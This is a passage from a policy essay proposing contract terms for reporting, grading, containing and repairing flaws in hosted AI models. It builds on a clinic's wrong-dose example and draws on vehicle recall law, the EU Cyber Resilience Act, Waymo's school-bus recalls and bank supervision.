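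### Let anyone report a flaw

A contract could accept reports only from appointed evaluators. The owner would receive few invalid reports, but evaluators who study deception and cyberattacks are unlikely to notice when a model gives the wrong dose of a drug. Customers would notice, but a patient who took the dose may not be a customer, and so may have no right to report it. If anyone may report, the owner risks a flood of invalid reports like the one that led Google to suspend one of its bounties.

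US vehicle law takes the widest option by letting any interested person ask the Secretary of Transportation to begin a proceeding about a defect. The Secretary has 120 days to decide and must publish the reasons for a refusal, according to FindLaw's *Petitions by interested persons for standards and enforcement*. The duty to give reasons is worth copying. The time limit is too long for the clinic, which would get 800 more bad answers before anyone decided whether to investigate.

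The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for software and connected devices, also lets anyone report a vulnerability to a national response team or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than only to the manufacturer. Each manufacturer must also offer a contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools. Someone who reported a jailbreak under a similar clause could at least expect to reach a person.

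The clinic could not use the Act itself, because a wrong dose is not a security vulnerability. The Act probably doesn't cover the clinic's model either. It covers an online service that a manufacturer builds for its own product, such as the servers behind its mobile app, but not a cloud service that somebody else designed.

A reasonable compromise is to accept reports from anyone but start the owner's deadline only when a report includes a result that others can repeat, such as 12 wrong doses in 100 attempts. This would exclude people who cannot run 100 tests, unless an evaluator or a patients' group is allowed to run the tests for them.

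### Put the burden of proof on whoever calls a flaw minor

The model's owner understands it best but saves money by grading a flaw as minor. The clinic pays nothing for the repair, so it is biased toward grading the flaw as serious. An independent grader has neither bias but needs funding, access and time to learn the system.

Under the U.S. Code, a vehicle manufacturer that considers a defect inconsequential to safety can apply for an exemption from repairing it. The regulator decides only after publishing a notice and letting any interested person argue against the exemption. An AI contract could reduce the grader's work with a similar rule, giving any repeatable flaw that could seriously injure someone the more urgent grade until the owner persuades the grader otherwise. Engineers would sometimes work on a flaw that turns out to be trivial.

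The grading scale also has to specify what the flaw's frequency is measured against. The clinic's bad answers make up 1 in 30 of its conversations about doses but 1 in 200 of all its conversations. If nobody else asked about the medicine, they might make up only 1 in a million of all the owner's conversations. If a flaw counted as urgent at 1 in 1,000, the owner could avoid that grade by using the largest total. The scale should therefore measure errors as a share of conversations of the affected kind.

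### Set separate deadlines for containment and repair

Existing laws give exact times for reporting a problem but are less exact about repairing it.

| Field | Duty | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Product security, EU | Warn the authorities that attackers are using a vulnerability | 24 hours |
| Product security, EU | Send a fuller notification | 72 hours |
| Product security, EU | Repair the vulnerability | "Without delay" |
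| Product security, EU | Send a final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available |
| Vehicles, US | Report a safety defect to the regulator | 5 working days after determining that it exists |
| Vehicles, US | Repair a vehicle that its owner brings in | 60 days before the law presumes unreasonable delay |

The EU's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The duty to repair begins in December 2027, when the full product rules start to apply (Ireland's NCSC, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). The five-day rule for vehicles comes from US federal regulations (Chan Robles, *49 C.F.R. Part 573*).

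"Without delay" allows for repairs of different difficulty, but it gives the clinic no date to enforce. A fixed number of days provides a date, but it may be impossible to meet for some flaws. The vehicle rule combines the two, because the regulator can extend the 60 days if it publishes a good reason before they run out. The manufacturer also names the earliest date parts will be available, and the U.S. Code lets the regulator reject that date.

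At 200 bad answers a month, a 90-day repair allows about 600 bad answers and a 14-day repair allows about 93. The shorter deadline greatly reduces bad answers, but a hasty repair might harm the other 39,800 conversations each month. Suppose that on day 14 the owner can add a filter that works as well as the clinic's, catching 80% of bad answers and blocking 2% of good ones, or rush out a retrained model that gives no wrong doses but refuses 10% of harmless requests.

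| What the owner does | Bad answers in 90 days | Good answers lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Careful repair on day 90 | 600 | 0 |
| Filter on day 14, careful repair on day 90 | 195 | 2,017 |
| Hasty retraining on day 14 | 93 | 10,083 |
| Careful repair on day 14, if possible | 93 | 0 |

Losing about five good answers for each bad one prevented is a good trade if a wrong dose could kill a patient and a patient who is refused an answer can call the clinic. Hasty retraining prevents 101 more bad answers than the filter but loses about 8,100 more good ones, or about 80 for each additional bad answer prevented. A clinic might still accept that to prevent a lethal dose, but the owner's other customers probably would not.

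Even the filter could do more harm than good for another customer. If only 1 in 20,000 of that customer's answers were bad, it would block about 500 good answers for each bad one it caught. The owner should therefore use it only where the flaw occurs.

A sensible clause would give the owner seven days to answer the report, 14 days to contain the flaw and 90 days to repair it. The owner could contain the flaw by adding a filter, returning to an older version or having the model temporarily refuse to discuss one medicine. The contract should also require the owner to offer the repair without forcing customers onto a new model. The European Union requires security updates to be separate from new features where this is technically feasible. It lets a manufacturer repair only its latest version if users of older ones can move to it free and without the expense of adapting their own systems. A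 clinic that has to rewrite its instructions and retest its filter bears such an expense.

### Agree on the test before the repair begins

A company can finish a repair on schedule and still leave people arguing about whether it worked, as happened with Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo owns the cars and updates their software itself, much as an AI company updates a hosted model. An update that reached most cars in September 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then stopped for school buses but drove on while children could still be crossing, because the software had determined that the cars were in the way of the bus.

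| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case |
| 30 October | Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reached all 3,067 cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decided on a formal recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | The regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked |

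The dates for 2025 come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo itself filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The fix reached every car 56 days after the first known case, and Waymo knew of no collisions. But Austin's school district complained in a letter in NHTSA's file that five violations had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the update.

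That explanation cannot cover the January case. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Waymo had repaired one cause of the behaviour, but another cause produced it again. A count of cars passing stopped buses would have included this incident, which a test of the new software alone could have missed.

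NHTSA has said that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. But the period after the fix was almost a year and the period before it about two months, so this does not show that the cars got worse. There is also no agreed standard of comparison. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates very roughly that the cars broke school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, while Waymo says they were better than humans from the start.

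Vehicle regulators, however, can rely on a law that defines what a driver must do at a stopped school bus, and on bus cameras that record whether a car did it. No comparable definition exists for a repaired model, so the contract has to supply one. The clinic's contract could require fewer than 1 wrong dose in 300 answers about the medicine, tested on questions the owner has not seen and sent through both the clinic's own assistant and the API. It should also limit the number of needless refusals.

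The owner could run this test cheaply, but it would be judging its own work. The clinic knows the medicine but may lack the staff. For serious flaws, the best choice is an independent evaluator paid from a common fund, with the clinic's pharmacists supplying the right answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare writing the test in advance to registering a medical trial, which stops researchers from changing the pass mark to fit the result.

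Checking the repair also takes time, about six working days of reading by a pharmacist in the clinic's case, so the contract should bar the company from changing the repaired version during the test. If the flaw returns within six months, the contract should reopen the case and treat the original deadline as already expired.

### Deadlines and superficial fixes

The main objection to binding deadlines is that a company racing to meet one will do whatever satisfies the clause. It might block the exact question in the report or train the model on the clinic's 12 examples. Engineers could also leave a deeper problem alone because a shallower one is due sooner.

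The risk is real, but it comes largely from deadlines that an owner can meet by releasing any fix. If the owner must pass a test on unseen questions by the deadline, blocking the reported question is not enough. Separate deadlines also help, because the contract can treat the deliberately superficial filter due on day 14 as temporary and still require a repair by day 90. Waymo's case suggests that repairs can be incomplete even without a statutory deadline, since the company chose its own timetable.

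Some flaws, however, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks, have no known lasting repair. For these flaws, a 90-day deadline would force the owner either to break the contract or to pretend the flaw was repaired. It would be better to let the owner apply for an extension, publish the reason and keep the containment in place until somebody finds a repair. Extensions could become routine, so each should need the grader's approval and expire after a fixed time.

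Short deadlines should also be rare. If an owner has enough engineers for ten urgent repairs but fifty flaws are rated urgent on the scale, it will probably repair all fifty badly.

### Publish dates, reasons and a name

Customers need some information about flaws to compare the companies that own the models, but publishing every detail would help attackers. The European Union requires manufacturers to describe a vulnerability and its severity once an update is available. Manufacturers may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if the risks of publishing sooner outweigh the benefits. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so this reason for delay should end much sooner, unless another company's model has the same flaw.

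Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish two durations for each new generation of model: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. They want to reveal "review debt", which builds up when a company starts its next model before it has dealt with serious findings about the last one. They do not treat a long review as proof of safety. For repairs, the record should show when the flaw was reported, when the owner answered, when the flaw was contained and when the fix passed its test. It should also name the executive who approved any refusal, so that an identifiable person is responsible.

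An owner can make such figures look better by counting from a later date. The five-day reporting period for vehicles begins only when somebody determines that a safety defect exists. Waymo's safety board decided on its recall 71 days after the first known case. An AI contract should count from when the report arrives, and an outside body should record that time.

Fear of lawsuits gives owners another reason to avoid written records. Under the EU's Act, notifying the authorities does not by itself increase a company's liability. This removes one deterrent to reporting, though injured people could still use other evidence that the company knew about the flaw.

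### Keep protection in place during an appeal

Either side may think the grader is wrong. The owner's board could hear an appeal quickly, but its directors answer to the same company. Courts are independent but slow. A panel of outside experts should probably hear disputes over severity first, and a court could later hear disputes about the contract.

The filter should stay on while the panel decides an appeal. If an appeal suspended the owner's duties, another 200 bad answers would get through during a 30-day hearing, and the owner would benefit from filing even weak appeals. The owner needs protection too, since a mistaken stop can deprive customers of thousands of good answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a fast right of appeal and a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. A seven-day limit would end a mistaken stop even if nobody reviewed it.

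Their term sheet for that body usefully bars companies under judgement from holding a seat, caps each contributor at 20% of the money, and gives members fixed three-year terms. But the body it describes judges companies' public answers about who holds control and does not evaluate models. It would need technical staff, and a pharmacist for the clinic's case, before it could rule on severity or extend a stop.

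The panel should also hear complaints that a repair was inadequate. The U.S. Code lets any interested person apply for a hearing on whether a vehicle manufacturer has met its duty, and the regulator must order specific action if it finds that the manufacturer has not. The regulator may decline to hold the hearing, which weakens the provision.

### Decide what happens if the owner refuses

In 2025, authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient. The school district could not force Waymo to suspend service.

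In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into closed construction zones. Days later Waymo issued two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for failures to obey manual traffic control (Sinkewicz (2026), *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The remedy for closed lanes was still in development at that point, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The state had removed the danger from its freeways before a repair was ready, without banning the cars from every road.

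Bank supervision has more steps between a request and a ban. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a supervisor who works inside the bank but is paid by the state or from a levy. The supervisor can ask questions, then issue a warning, then an order, and eventually withdraw the bank's licence. Each bank also has a published capital ratio, which measures how much of its own money backs its lending, and the supervisor intervenes when the ratio falls below a set level. Embedded AI evaluators have no agreed measure like this and no power to act on one.

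Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an independent supervisor authority to stop training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive. None of these powers covers the clinic's problem, a flaw in a model already on sale. A drafter would have to add the power to stop a company from offering a model with a serious flaw after the repair deadline.

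For the wrong dose, the steps could be these:

1. If the owner misses the 14-day deadline, a named executive explains why in writing and the board receives the case.
2. After 30 days without containment, the owner may not sell the model to new healthcare customers. US vehicle law has a similar rule, which forbids dealers to deliver a new car under recall before its repair.
3. After 45 days without containment, or 90 days without a repair or an extension, the supervisor orders the owner to block answers about the medicine.
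4. If the owner still refuses, or a narrower block cannot contain the danger, the supervisor stops the whole model.

The third step would affect at most the clinic's 6,000 monthly conversations about doses, and far fewer if the block covered only one medicine. The fourth would affect all 40,000 of the clinic's monthly conversations and every other customer's as well. The supervisor might have to begin with the fourth step if a jailbreak helps people build weapons.

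A power that nobody uses gives little protection. The Swiss regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and proof that somebody has used or tested the stop. As a yearly drill, an owner could block one harmless topic for an hour while the supervisor times how long the block takes to reach every customer.

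A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, and an owner facing an expensive stop on training or release could withdraw or move the model to another subsidiary. The first company to sign might lose business to rivals that hadn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that these stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, and that cloud providers, insurers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. A national health service buying for thousands of clinics might be able to impose such a condition, but a small clinic has little chance of doing so alone.

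Only a law can bind an owner that never signs an agreement, and a law can also cover an owner that runs out of money. Under the U.S. Code, a vehicle manufacturer that files for bankruptcy must still carry out its recalls, and the government's claim for them gets priority. An AI law could also require the owner to hand the model's weights to a trustee who can pay engineers to finish the repair or switch the model off.
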